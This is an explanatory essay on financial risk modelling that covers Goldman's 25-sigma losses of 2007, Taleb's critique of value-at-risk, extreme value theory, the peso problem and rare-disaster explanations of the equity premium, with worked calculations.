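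Dowd and colleagues accept that Goldman could have been unlucky, and they ask investors whether they would prefer an incredibly unlucky manager or an incompetent one. But a competent manager could have used a model that omitted something hard to observe, such as how many other funds held the same shares. Dowd and colleagues also dismiss too quickly the defence that real losses have fat tails, arguing that moving the decimal point a hundred places makes no practical difference. Under the t distribution above, a 25-sigma day should happen about once in 2,000 years, which is rare but no longer absurd in an industry with hundreds of funds.

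Fat tails explain a single 25-sigma loss much better than they explain "several days in a row". Even under the t distribution, two consecutive 25-sigma days would be expected only about once in a billion years if daily losses were independent. The run of losses is therefore evidence that something had changed and stayed that way for several days.

Option traders seem to have revised their model after the 1987 crash. In *Recovering Probability Distributions from Option Prices*, Jackwerth and Rubinstein (1996) inferred probabilities from the prices of S&P 500 options. After the crash, the implied probability of a three-sigma fall over a year (a loss of about 36%) was about ten times higher than under a lognormal model, in which the logarithm of the price follows a normal curve. For a four-sigma fall (about 46%), it was about a hundred times higher. Part of the difference arises because investors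 pay extra for protection against a crash, so these figures probably overstate how likely traders thought one was.

### What makes the count so large

Bayes' rule shows that some part of the model was wrong, but not which part. A sigma count is a loss divided by an estimate of volatility, so an estimate that is too low makes any loss look more extreme. The simulated strategy lost 6.85% over the three bad days. Its daily volatility in 2006 was 0.52%, which gives a three-day sigma of 0.52% × √3, or 0.90%, and makes the loss 7.6 sigma, the figure Khandani and Lo give. But in 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom, its daily volatility had been 1.68%. At that volatility, the same loss is less than 2.4 sigma, and a normal curve would produce one at least that bad about once in every hundred three-day periods.

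Pooling all twelve years from 1995 to 2006 gives a daily volatility of about 0.9%, which makes the three-day loss about 4.4 sigma. This is a more neutral choice than using the volatility of 2000 alone, because managers could not have known that 2007 would resemble 2000. A longer window would have made the loss much less surprising, but 4.4-sigma losses are so rare under a normal curve that the curve is still not believable.

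A change in leverage can also make a volatility estimate stale. Leverage multiplies losses and volatility equally, so constant leverage does not change the sigma count. But if a fund estimates volatility from its own past returns and has since doubled its leverage, every loss will appear to be twice as many sigmas as it should.

Volatility can also change faster than any estimation window can follow. Bates (2019) points out that the crash of October 1987 took all day, and that studies of intraday prices suggest there were no sudden jumps. Measured against that day's volatility, the fall was only about two sigma. This is an explanation in hindsight, because nobody could have known that volatility the evening before. It suggests that the normal curve may describe short periods tolerably well, and that the larger error was assuming the day would be about as volatile as the weeks before it.

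The same explanation fits October 2008. In a column reposted by The Economic Populist, economists counted two daily changes of more than 10% that month, while long-run daily volatility was 1.032%. If volatility were fixed at that level, such a change would be expected only once in many trillions of years. If volatility had risen to 5% for the month, a 10% move in either direction would occur about once every 22 trading days, and two in one month would be unremarkable.

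Neither of these explanations quite fits the start of the August 2007 losses, because the market as a whole was calm on the Tuesday and Wednesday. Salmon objected at the time, in *One Question for David Viniar*, that markets had been volatile but not outrageously so, which is true of the indices. The extreme moves were in the gap between the shares quantitative funds had bought and those they had sold short, which crowding can explain. When many funds hold the same positions, each fund's risk depends on whether the others have to sell. Past returns do not reveal that risk if the others have never had to sell.

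A longer window would not have helped much here. Khandani and Lo tested their strategy on data from August and September 1998, when Russia's default and the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management caused a rush to sell in the bond markets. The strategy was almost unaffected. In 1998 such strategies held less money, they probably used less leverage, and fewer firms combined them with bets on credit. A risk manager in 2007 could have included that whole crisis in the calibration window and concluded that long/short share portfolios were safe in a panic.

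### What Viniar may have meant

Viniar may only have been reporting what Goldman's model produced, without believing that the losses were as improbable as it implied. He also said that the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be", a remark that Dowd and colleagues quote with some irony. He would have had no reason to reassess this if he had taken the 25-sigma figure literally. In a statement the same day, Goldman attributed the losses to crowded trades, higher volatility and higher correlations, not to bad luck.

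Another Goldman document supports this reading less clearly. *The Quants Explain Disaster* (New York Times, 2007) quotes a report in which the bank called the events "completely unprecedented" and said nobody could have forecast their size. The bank also admitted that too many managers had been using the same factors, the characteristics by which their models rank shares, and proposed finding ways to measure how popular each factor was. An anonymous hedge fund manager replied in the same article that hundred-year storms hit financial markets every few years, and that only the lack of one in the years just before was unprecedented.

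Goldman was probably right that the data contained no precedent for that week, as the 1998 simulation suggests. That is a poor excuse for having relied on the data, especially for funds whose leverage had grown as their strategies became less profitable. Euromoney's *Monday August 13* reports that Viniar also blamed a market dislocation that did not reflect the shares' real value. Friday's rebound suggests he was at least partly right, but a leveraged fund has to survive until prices recover. Goldman had $2 billion to put into GEO, which it managed, but many other managers had already sold by Thursday night.

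## Fat tails and Taleb's critique of value-at-risk

Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, under which a 25-sigma day should come about once in 2,000 years, has a power-law tail. Beyond a certain size, the chance of a loss greater than x is approximately

P(loss > x) = C × x⁻ᵃ,

where C is a constant and a is the tail index. A lower index means a fatter tail. With an index of 3, doubling the size of a loss divides its probability by 2³, or 8, whether the loss goes from 5% to 10% or from 20% to 40%. Under a normal distribution, doubling a loss from 5 sigma to 10 divides its probability by about 4 × 10¹⁶.

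If the tail index is 2 or lower, the variance is infinite. Any sample still has a finite standard deviation, but it jumps whenever a new extreme arrives and does not converge as the sample grows. If the index is 1 or lower, the mean is infinite too.

### From cotton prices to an index near 3

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot brought power laws into the study of market prices, testing them on cotton. In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), he replaced the normal curve for changes in the logarithm of a price with a family of distributions he called stable Paretian. If independent daily changes follow one of these distributions, monthly changes follow the same one on a larger scale, so extremes do not average out over time. Mandelbrot (2001) later counted some other commodities, securities and interest rates among the model's successes, and noted that the economist Eugene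 Fama had soon extended it.

The fat-tailed members of this family all have an index below 2. If the model is right, cotton prices have no finite variance, so a VaR calculated from their standard deviation uses a quantity that doesn't exist.

Later estimates were higher. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calls an index of 3 the "cubic" value commonly noticed in finance. Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, reports that physicists have found averages between 2 and 3 in economic data, in a literature covering more than 20 million observations. His own 40,000 or so estimates, across different samples and variables, vary widely around these values.

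At a tail index of 3 the variance is finite, so volatility is at least a meaningful quantity. A t distribution with three degrees of freedom has this index. Scaled to the same sigma as a normal curve, it gives a 5-sigma daily loss about every two and a half years, compared with nearly 14,000 years under the normal curve, and a 25-sigma loss about every three centuries. With four degrees of freedom, a 5-sigma loss occurs about every 3.8 years. Twenty years of data would contain about eight 5-sigma losses with three degrees of freedom and five with four, too small a difference to tell the two distributions apart, even though the wait for a 25-sigma loss is seven times as long with four.

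Fat tails have much less effect on VaR itself. Under the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the 99% VaR is 2.62 sigma, compared with 2.33 under the normal distribution. The 95% VaR is lower than the normal one, at 1.36 sigma instead of 1.65, because fat-tailed returns include more very small and very large moves and fewer in between. The effect is larger beyond the VaR, where the average loss in the worst 1% of days is 4.0 sigma instead of 2.7.

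### Taleb's argument

Nassim Taleb attacked VaR in a magazine interview at the start of 1997. The finance professor Philippe Jorion criticised the interview, and Taleb replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997). By Taleb's account, they agreed on many core points, but he wanted banks to suspend VaR as "potentially dangerous malpractice", while Jorion wanted to supplement it with other methods. Taleb restated his case with more statistics in September 2008, during the banking crisis.

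Taleb's argument starts from the claim that a few extreme moves dominate total risk. He measured how much of the kurtosis came from the largest daily move in each of 43 stock indices, currencies, commodities and interest rates. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations, measured in standard deviations. In 10,000 days of normally distributed returns, the largest move would contribute about 0.6% of it. The largest move contributed 79% for the S&P 500 over 56 years and 94% for silver over 46 years.

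Fourth powers exaggerate the effect. Taleb's figures for the S&P 500 imply a largest move of about 25 sigma, presumably on 19 October 1987. A single day of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variance over 56 years. But one extreme move can bankrupt a leveraged firm, even if its returns on the other 14,000 days were good. Taleb gave Jorion the example of a trader of Chicago legend who "made 8 million in eight years and lost 80 million in eight minutes".

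Extreme moves are also the least likely to appear in a sample. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) uses the rule of thumb that measuring the frequency of a once-in-1,000-days event takes about 3,000 days of data. A once-in-5,000-days event would take 15,000 days, or 60 years of trading. Even then, the estimate rests on about three events. A 250-day window will usually contain none.

Averages calculated from a sample that lacks the extremes are misleading. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives an extreme example, a one-sided power law with a tail fat enough to produce the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth. About 92% of observations from this distribution fall below its true mean, so the mean of a small sample will usually be too low.

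Taleb overstates the problem with the mean for market returns, which have thinner tails than that. He calculates that it takes 120 observations from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom to match the precision of 30 normal ones. He compares distributions with the same average absolute deviation, which gives this t distribution a standard deviation 1.25 times the normal one. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, so 1.25² × 30, or about 47 observations, should be enough.

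Taleb's argument is stronger for the variance, which matters more for VaR. If returns have a tail index of 3, squared returns have an index of 1.5 and therefore infinite variance. The error in an estimated variance then shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations, rather than the square root as it does for normal returns. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four.

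Finally, Taleb argues that risk figures affect behaviour. He told Jorion that a precise figure encourages untrained people to take misdirected risks with shareholders' money and gives bankers an alibi after a disaster. In *The Fourth Quadrant* he adds that risk figures lead people to take more risk even when they know the figures are unreliable. He cites experiments he was running with Dan Goldstein, in which people accepted a risk more readily when it was described as striking "once every thirty years" than when it was described as "3% a year". He gives no numerical results, so this is weak support for the general claim.

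Till Guldimann, who had led the development of VaR at J.P. Morgan, told the journalist Joe Nocera that once banks rewarded managers for making profits with a low VaR, managers took large positions that earned small gains almost all the time and very rarely made a huge loss. One such position was selling credit-default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default.

Suppose a trader sells insurance that brings in $10,000 a day and has one chance in 1,000 each day of costing $20 million. The expected payout is $20,000 a day, so the position loses about $10,000 a day on average. Yet its 99% VaR shows no loss, because the $20 million loss falls within the worst 1% of outcomes, which the measure excludes. The trader will typically collect about four years of bonuses before the loss occurs. Selling put options, which give someone else the right to sell shares to the trader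 at a fixed price, has a similar effect. The risk consultant Marc Groz called this "stuffing risk into the tails".

### Limiting the loss instead of forecasting it

In 2008 Taleb proposed changing the position rather than the model. He divided decisions into simple ones, which depend only on whether something happens, and complex ones, which also depend on how large it is. He also divided random quantities into thin-tailed and fat-tailed ones. Statistics works well enough in three of the four combinations. For the fourth quadrant, complex decisions about fat-tailed quantities, he advises against relying on any estimate of remote losses.

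A firm can leave the fourth quadrant by capping its possible losses, whether by buying insurance, holding spare capital or borrowing less. Taleb also describes a "barbell" portfolio, with most of the money in government bills and a small part in very risky assets. If 90% is in bills, the risky part can lose no more than 10% of the total, whatever its tail index. VaR's defenders had said it would have prevented the derivatives losses at Orange County, California, and Procter & Gamble. Taleb replied in 1997 that the cause was extreme leverage, which a clerk could have found with an abacus.

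Taleb also proposed that risk managers list what the firm would lose at particular prices, without attaching probabilities. In a review of one of Taleb's books, Jorion (2001) objected that Taleb's alternative was no different from stress testing. Jorion was largely right, since a stress test also calculates losses under a stated scenario. Taleb dismissed stress testing in 2008 as a "sucker's method" because its scenarios usually come from the past, but a list of prices drawn up by an experienced trader could have the same weakness.

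### Jorion's defence and Goldman's decision in December 2006

Jorion, who never claimed that VaR measured the worst case, warned in *Risk2* (1996) that VaR figures contain estimation error but still considered them indispensable. If returns are normal and volatility is constant, 250 days of data give sigma with a standard error of about 4.5%. For the invented bank with a VaR of $1.56 million, two standard errors are about $140,000 either way. Taleb replied that volatility changes far too much for such precision.

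In the 2001 review, Jorion agreed that recent data are inadequate for measuring infrequent risks. After the losses of 1998, he wrote that bank losses larger than VaR merely reflected the measure's well-known limitations, since losses should exceed VaR with some regularity. He also complained that critics of risk-based capital rules offered no plausible alternative. Rules that ignore market risk, such as the 1988 Basel accord, encourage banks to take more of it.

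Risk managers whom Nocera interviewed made a similar defence after 2008. One compared VaR to an aircraft's altimeter, which has a margin of error that pilots know how to handle. Taleb replied that an altimeter's errors follow a normal curve, while the size of VaR's errors is much less well known. Aaron Brown, a former risk manager at Morgan Stanley, called VaR "a peacetime statistic", but also said that a firm that ignored the ordinary 99% of days would not have a business.

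Defenders of risk models could point to Goldman Sachs. In December 2006 its mortgage business lost money ten days in a row. The losses were small, but Goldman checked every day whether each business's profit and loss was consistent with its risk models, and Viniar told Nocera that none of the firm's models mattered more than the daily profit and loss. About 15 people, including risk managers and senior traders, met for three hours to review the firm's positions, its VaR figures and its other models. The traders said the market felt as if it would get worse. Goldman then sold or hedged mortgage securities and avoided the losses that hit Bear Stearns, Merrill Lynch and others the following summer.

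The run of losses justified a meeting but not much more. If gains and losses are equally likely, a desk will have ten losing days in a row by chance in about one year in nine. The losses were also a signal about the market's direction, whereas VaR estimates the size of losses. VaR helped the firm assess its daily results, but the firm also relied heavily on its traders' judgement. Goldman's system was not reliable everywhere, since its quantitative equity fund lost about a third of its value the next August. In 2008 the firm struggled to raise cash and became a bank holding company.

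### What survives of the critique

Taleb's own data support a limited use of VaR. For his 43 variables, he found that the average size of moves in one year helped predict the average size in the next, but that moves beyond 7% did not predict later ones. Ordinary volatility is therefore fairly predictable and extreme losses are much less so, which is close to what Jorion said.

VaR is also a simple quantity in Taleb's classification, because it concerns only whether a loss exceeds a limit, and he accepts that a bank may calculate it correctly. His call to suspend VaR was therefore too broad. A bank that stops using it for traders' daily limits needs another way to compare its desks, and a list of scenarios would leave much of the comparison to opinion.

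Taleb's objection to using VaR to decide how much capital a bank needs holds up against the replies. Solvency depends on the size of rare losses, and fat tails raise those far more than they raise VaR. Guldimann had every reason to defend VaR, yet his account of managers gaming it also supports Taleb. The claim that risk figures cause excessive risk-taking is less well supported, since Danielsson and his colleagues found that lenders took more risk in calm periods long before VaR existed.

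### Extreme value theory

Modellers can use extreme value theory to estimate the losses beyond VaR. They fit a separate curve to the largest losses instead of fitting one curve to all returns, because thousands of ordinary days contain little information about the tail and can make the curve fit it poorly.

In the usual method, the modeller chooses a threshold u, such as a daily loss of 2%, and keeps only the losses above it. For a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Given that a loss exceeds u, the chance that it exceeds u by more than y is

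(1 + ξy/β)^(-1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale of the excess losses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(-y/β), an exponential tail that falls much faster. If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit.

A modeller who believes that the tail is a power law can estimate the index more directly with the Hill estimator. For the k losses above the threshold, X₁ to Xₖ, it is

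a = k ÷ [ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + … + ln(Xₖ/u)].

Losses far above the threshold make the logarithms larger and the estimated index smaller. If the losses above 3% are 3.5%, 4%, 5% and 8%, the logarithms add up to 1.93 and the estimate is 4 ÷ 1.93, or about 2.1.

Suppose that losses exceed 2% on 50 of 1,000 days, and that β is 0.8%. The formula then gives the 99% VaR, which is the loss that the portfolio should exceed on one day in 100. It also gives the loss that the portfolio should exceed on one day in 10,000, or once in 40 years.

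| Tail | ξ | Exceeded one day in 100 | Exceeded one day in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | 3.3% | 7.0% |
| Index 4 | 0.25 | 3.6% | 13.9% |
| Index 3 | 0.33 | 3.7% | 18.6% |
| Index 2 | 0.50 | 4.0% | 36.2% |

The 99% VaR hardly depends on the tail index, because the sample contains ten losses at least that large, but the 40-year loss depends on it heavily. Historical simulation can't usefully estimate such a loss, because it can't produce one larger than the worst in its window. Taleb compares this to building levees only as high as the worst past flood, even though that flood must itself have exceeded every earlier one. With a tail index of 3, the worst loss in 10,000 days should be about 2.2 times as large as the worst in 1,000 days. Under a normal curve, it would be only about a fifth larger.

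Taleb has both criticized and used these methods. In a 2008 footnote, he wrote that extreme value theory "works better on computers than in the real world", because its results depend on an index that nobody can measure well. In his 2020 book, he recommends estimating the index first and calculating the mean from it, because the index carries information about losses that the sample lacks. The two positions are compatible if one allows a large margin for error when using the estimate.

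That margin is wide because the standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly a/√k. With 50 exceedances and an estimate of 3, the 95% range is about 2.2 to 3.8. The generalised Pareto fit makes weaker assumptions and is less certain. For a ξ of 0.33, its range runs from about zero to 0.7, which includes every case in the table and worse ones. Reducing the standard error of the Hill estimate to 0.1 would take 900 exceedances, or 72 years of data if one day in 20 exceeds the threshold.

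Lowering the threshold gives the modeller more exceedances, but it brings in ordinary losses that may not follow the same curve as the extreme ones. Taleb's pooled data for the 43 variables show how much the choice of threshold can matter. In a power-law tail, the average loss beyond a threshold is a/(a - 1) times the threshold, so the index a can be calculated from each average. The thresholds below are multiples of the mean absolute deviation, which is the average size of a move.

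| Threshold | Falls beyond it | Average fall beyond it | Implied index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,415 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 95 | 14.7 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 11 | 38.8 | 2.1 |

Part of the decline in the index may come from pooling, because the markets with the fattest tails supply most of the largest moves. The last estimate also rests on only 11 falls. But a modeller who had used the lowest threshold, where data are plentiful, would have assumed a much thinner tail than the largest falls suggest. Taleb reports an average error of more than 1 in his estimates of the index, and finds that an even smaller error can change the expected loss beyond a threshold by a factor of more than ten. Some of what he counts as error is probably a real difference between markets, though that doesn't help a modeller with a short record of only one market.

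These calculations also assume that exceedances are independent, but large losses come in clusters. If the 50 exceedances come from ten turbulent episodes, they may provide little more information than ten independent losses, which would raise the standard error of the Hill estimate from about 0.4 to almost 1. The modeller can keep only the worst loss in each episode, but this leaves very few losses to fit. Alternatively, the modeller can divide each return by that day's estimated volatility and fit the tail to the results. This removes much of the clustering, but the tail estimate then also depends on the volatility forecast.

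Any estimate of a loss larger than any on record assumes that the curve fitted to past losses also holds beyond them. More data of the same kind can make the curve more accurate, but they can't show whether a larger loss would have a different cause. Traders also learn from each crisis, which changes the next one. In his 1997 reply, Taleb recalled that bond prices rose sharply during the crash of 1987 and that traders came to expect the same again. That expectation misled traders, including Taleb, in the smaller crash of 1989.

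## The peso problem and disasters missing from the sample

Extreme value theory needs data that include at least a few large losses. The Mexican peso's exchange rate had none from April 1954 to August 1976, while the government kept it at 12.50 to the US dollar. A value-at-risk model calibrated on any part of those 22 years would have shown almost no currency risk. Yet interest rates on pesos stayed above those on dollars, so investors could easily profit by converting dollars into pesos, earning the higher rate and converting back at the fixed exchange rate.

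On 31 August 1976 the government let the peso float. Accounts usually put the fall at 46%. A Mexican study, *Política económica en la globalización*, gives an average rate of 20.21 pesos to the dollar for that December, a fall of 38%, and mentions large swings in the months between. The 46% probably refers to a lower point that autumn. Either fall was big enough to wipe out many years of extra interest.

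The high peso rates therefore made sense if investors had thought all along that a devaluation was possible. An economist who looked only at the years before 1976 would have concluded that investors were making the same mistake year after year. This is a peso problem, a biased inference that arises when a rare event is missing from the sample or appears in it less often than its true probability implies.

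Kenneth Rogoff studied the case at MIT, in a 1977 manuscript and his 1980 doctoral thesis. Krasker (1980) used the term in the title of a paper, *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, which took its example from the trade in German marks during the hyperinflation of the 1920s. Krasker argued that a small chance of a large change in an exchange rate can invalidate the standard tests of whether a currency market is efficient. Many economists credit the term to Milton Friedman, but that attribution is uncertain.

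### What a missing disaster does to an average

Suppose investors believe the peso has a 5% chance each year of losing 46% of its value, an expected loss of 2.3% a year. If dollars pay 5%, pesos must pay about 7.5% to be equally attractive. In every year without a devaluation, the holder of pesos earns 2.5 percentage points more than the holder of dollars. The forward price of the peso, at which traders agree today to exchange currencies later, includes the same discount, so in those years it turns out to be lower than the peso's actual price. *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* sets out a model in which traders are fully rational and their forecast errors still look predictable.

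The size of the bias is easy to derive. Let an investment return g in an ordinary year and g − L in a disaster year, and let p be the yearly chance of a disaster. The true average return is g − pL. A sample of n years with k disasters has an average of g − (k/n)L, so its error is

(p − k/n) × L.

A sample with no disasters overstates the average return by the probability of a disaster times the return lost in one, however long the sample is. If returns average 7% without a disaster, and each period has a 5% chance of a disaster that lowers the return by 40 percentage points, the true average is 5%, but the sample gives 7%.

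The usual margin of error does not account for disasters missing from the sample. If ordinary returns have a volatility of 2%, twenty quiet years give an average return of 7% with a standard error of 0.45 points and a 95% range of about 6.1% to 7.9%. The true average is well outside that range. The volatility estimate is even worse, at about 2% when the true figure, including disasters, is 8.9%.

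The chance of 20 years without a disaster is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Another 38% of 20-year samples contain exactly one disaster and give the right average, while the other 26% contain two or more and make the investment look worse than it is. The average is unbiased across all possible samples, but a researcher has only one. If it contains no disaster, its mean return is too high and its volatility too low. Over 60 years, the chance of seeing no disaster falls to about 5%. But if those 60 years contain no disaster, the error in the mean return is still 2 points, and the smaller standard error makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

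### What zero events can show

A quiet record does put some limit on how frequent disasters can be. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the answer is

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, n years without a disaster put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the annual probability of one. Twenty quiet years give a limit of 15% (13.9% without the approximation), which still allows a disaster every seven years on average. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 quiet years. The rule also assumes that the years are independent and that the probability stays the same. Ten countries with 20 quiet years each do not amount to 200 independent trials if a single war would hit all ten.

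The 95% means that if p were above the limit, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. A risk manager usually wants to know the probability that p is below the limit, which need not be 95%. Calculating it requires Bayes' rule and a prior, a statement of how likely each value of p seemed before the record began.

A beta distribution is a convenient prior for *p* and acts like an imaginary earlier record added to the real one. If the imaginary record contains *a* disasters in *N* years, then after *n* real years without a disaster the estimate of *p* is *a*/(*N* + *n*).

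| Prior, as an imaginary record | Estimate before | After 20 quiet years | After 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 disaster in 2 years | 50% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 disaster in 20 years | 5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 disasters in 100 years | 5% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| 1 disaster in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The top row uses a prior that treats every value of p as equally likely. After 20 quiet years, the four estimates differ by a factor of more than 40, even though they are based on the same data. Two people who both start at 5% also reach different estimates, because one was more confident in that figure. Twenty quiet years are weak evidence. If a manager initially thinks it equally likely that disasters are impossible and that they have a 5% chance each year, those 20 years lower the probability of the second possibility only from 50% to 26%.

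The prior therefore needs separate evidence, which economists have looked for in other countries' records and in option prices.

### Rare disasters and the return on shares

Shares have earned far more than safe assets in the long run, and the difference is called the equity premium. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011) describes international data in which shares returned 8.4% a year after inflation and short-term government bills returned 1.3%. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that a standard economic model could explain only a small part of the premium in the United States.

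In that kind of model, shares earn a premium because they do badly when people are poor and value money most. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly the value of money rises as consumption falls. With a γ of 4, someone whose consumption halves values an extra dollar 2⁴, or 16, times as much. The premium is roughly γσ², where σ is the volatility of consumption growth. Consumption is fairly steady, so with a σ of 2% and a γ of 4 the premium should be only 0.16 percentage points.

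In *The equity risk premium*, Rietz (1988) added an unlikely but severe crash to the model. He argued that shareholders who earned high returns in a period without a crash had been paid for "the crashes that happened not to occur". His model produced a high premium with reasonable risk aversion, provided the crashes were "plausibly severe and not too improbable".

Mehra and Prescott (1988) replied in *The Equity Risk Premium* by asking for historical evidence that identified the improbable events and measured their probability over time. This fair request went largely unmet until Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, counted every fall of 15% or more in real GDP per person in 35 countries. Because a war or depression can last for years, he measured each fall over consecutive years and counted it as one event. He excluded five falls after wars, which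 mostly reflected cuts in military spending. That left 60 events in 100 years, a probability of 1.7% per country per year, with an average fall of 29%.

If b is the fraction by which a disaster reduces both consumption and the payout on shares, and bills always pay in full, the premium becomes approximately

γσ² + p × the average of b[(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1].

The term in square brackets measures how much more a dollar is worth during the disaster, and it grows very fast with b. With a γ of 4, Barro's 60 contractions make the disaster term about 5.8 percentage points. The US had only one such contraction in the same century, the 31% fall of 1929–33, and using US data alone reduces the disaster term to 1.1 points. An estimate based only on US history would therefore miss four-fifths of the premium that the pooled record implies.

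Pooling works only if the countries face similar risks, and a rough check supports that assumption. If every country had a 1.7% chance of a disaster each year, each would have an 18% chance of going a century without one, so about six of the 35 should have had none. Five had none (Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia and India), so a country with a clean record may just have been lucky.

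But the 60 events are far from independent. Most belong to one of the two world wars or the Great Depression, and Barro suggests counting those three global shocks instead, which gives a frequency of 3% a year. A rate estimated from three events in a century has a 95% range of roughly 0.6% to 8.8%. The ten contractions of 45% or more contribute about 85% of the premium's disaster term, and all ten happened in the Second World War, so the explanation of share returns over a century depends mostly on that war.

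Barro and Ursua extended the count to 40 countries for GDP and 28 for consumption, and lowered the threshold for a disaster to 10%. They found 183 disasters in GDP and 125 in consumption, both averaging about 21% in size and between three and four years in length. They spent much of their effort repairing the data. National accounts tend to have gaps in the worst crises, when nobody is collecting statistics, and earlier compilers had often filled these by drawing a straight line between the years on either side, which hid the disaster. The new series also covered China, Turkey and Russia, where consumption fell by 71% during the First World War, the revolution and the civil war.

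Using data only from a calm period understates economic risk, just as it does in a bank's risk model. In the richer countries, annual growth in GDP and consumption had a standard deviation of about 3% after the Second World War and nearly 6% over the full record.

The fatness of the tail remains uncertain, even with more data. Barro and Ursua report power-law fits to the ratio of normal to disaster output, with an index of 3.5 for GDP and 4.2 for consumption, each with a standard error of about 1. In the model, the premium is finite only if the index is greater than γ. With a γ of 4, the premium is finite using the consumption estimate and infinite using the GDP estimate, although the two estimates differ by less than one standard error.

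### Carry trades and the Swiss franc

In a carry trade, an investor borrows money in a low-interest currency and invests it in a high-interest one. If the trade carried only ordinary risk, exchange-rate losses should on average cancel the extra interest. In practice, high-interest currencies have tended to rise, so carry traders have earned a currency gain as well as the interest.

Farhi and Gabaix (2016), in *Rare Disasters and Exchange Rates*, distinguish two disaster-based explanations of carry trade profits. On the "pure peso" view, the profits exist only because the sample has too few crashes, and the average profit over a long enough record would be zero. On the "rare disasters" view, carry traders profit on average even over a complete record, because they lose money in a world crisis, when money is most valuable, and demand compensation for that risk. In the peso example, an interest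 gap of 2.5 points would fit the first view, while a gap of 5 points with the same probabilities would require the second.

The Swiss franc is usually the borrowed currency in these trades. In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs, and it bought euros to defend this floor. The floor held for more than three years, until the bank abandoned it without warning on 15 January 2015. The euro fell below one franc within minutes and ended the day near that level. Clients of FXCM, a large currency broker, lost about $225 million more than they had in their accounts, and the broker needed a $300 million emergency loan.

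A model that put the daily volatility of the euro-franc exchange rate at 0.1% would have given a 99% VaR of 0.23%. A fall from 1.20 to 1.00 is 17%, or about 170 sigma. The Swiss National Bank's purchases had kept daily moves small before January 2015, so those moves contained almost no information about what would happen when the purchases stopped. The rule of three would have been more useful. The floor had lasted about 870 weekdays, so the rule puts the daily chance of its ending at 0.34% at most, with 95% confidence, which allows a chance of almost 60% over a year.

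### Option prices as outside evidence

An option to sell euros at 1.15 francs was worth something only if the floor might break before the option expired, so any price above zero was evidence of a risk that the exchange rate did not show.

The same reasoning gives rough probabilities for shares. Suppose a share index stands at 100, a put option at 70 costs $0.36, and a put at 69 costs $0.32. A trader who buys the first and sells the second pays $0.04 and receives $1 if the index ends below 69. Ignoring interest, the market price of a dollar received in a crash of about 30% or more is therefore 4 cents. If investors were indifferent to risk, that price would mean they put the chance of such a crash at 4%. If they value a dollar in a crash four times as much as an ordinary dollar, the implied chance is about 1%.

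Nobody can directly observe how much more disasters matter for prices than they would if investors were indifferent to risk. Farhi and Gabaix calculate a multiple of five, using Barro and Ursua's earlier disaster figures. A different model would give a different multiple, and so a different estimate of the probability of disaster. A high put price can also mean that the dealers who sell puts are short of capital.

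Until the crash of October 1987, puts on the S&P 500 at different strike prices had roughly the same implied volatility, the volatility at which a standard formula reproduces the option's price. Since then, puts with strikes far below the market have had higher implied volatility. This skew produced the high crash probabilities that Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated from option prices. By the end of 1988, a 250-day calibration window no longer contained the crash, but the skew was still there.

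David Bates reported in 1991 that option prices between October 1986 and August 1987 had reflected traders' fear of a crash, but that prices in the two months just before the October 1987 crash had reflected no strong fear. Option prices add the judgement of people with money at stake, which is valuable when past returns have been calm. However, those people learn from much the same history and can make the same mistakes.

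### Can an unseen disaster explain anything?

The model can account for almost any premium if the size and frequency of disasters can be chosen freely. The table shows how often a contraction of each size would have to occur to produce a premium of 6 points with a γ of 4, and the chance that a century would pass without one.

| Size of contraction | Required frequency | Chance of none in a century |
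|---|---|---|
| 30% | once in 16 years | 0.1% |
| 40% | once in 45 years | 10% |
| 50% | once in 125 years | 45% |
| 60% | once in 380 years | 77% |
| 70% | once in 1,430 years | 93% |

A century of data can refute the first row but provides little evidence against the last. An economist who is free to choose the last row after seeing the share returns hasn't explained them. A good fit to past prices doesn't help much either. Parra-Alvarez, Posch and Schrimpf, in *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the CCAPM*, show that when a feared disaster is absent from the sample, simple models without disasters can fit prices almost perfectly, but only with implausible values for risk aversion and patience.

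To make the hypothesis testable, an economist has to estimate the size and frequency of disasters from evidence other than the returns being explained. Barro's count does this for shares. The economist must then use the same figures to predict something else, such as real interest rates, which should fall when a disaster becomes more likely because people want more safe assets. Barro points out that expected real rates in the United States were low during major wars, which most models do not explain well.

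The theory also requires shares to lose much more than bills in a disaster, and the record on this is mixed. Between 1929 and 1932, American shares lost 16.5% a year after inflation while bills gained 9.3%, as required. In France from 1914 to 1918, shares lost 5.7% a year and bills lost 9.3%. Barro allows for partial default on bills, which reduces the premium. The problem is serious because the largest contractions in his data came from war, and governments at war often repay lenders in money that has lost much of its value to inflation.

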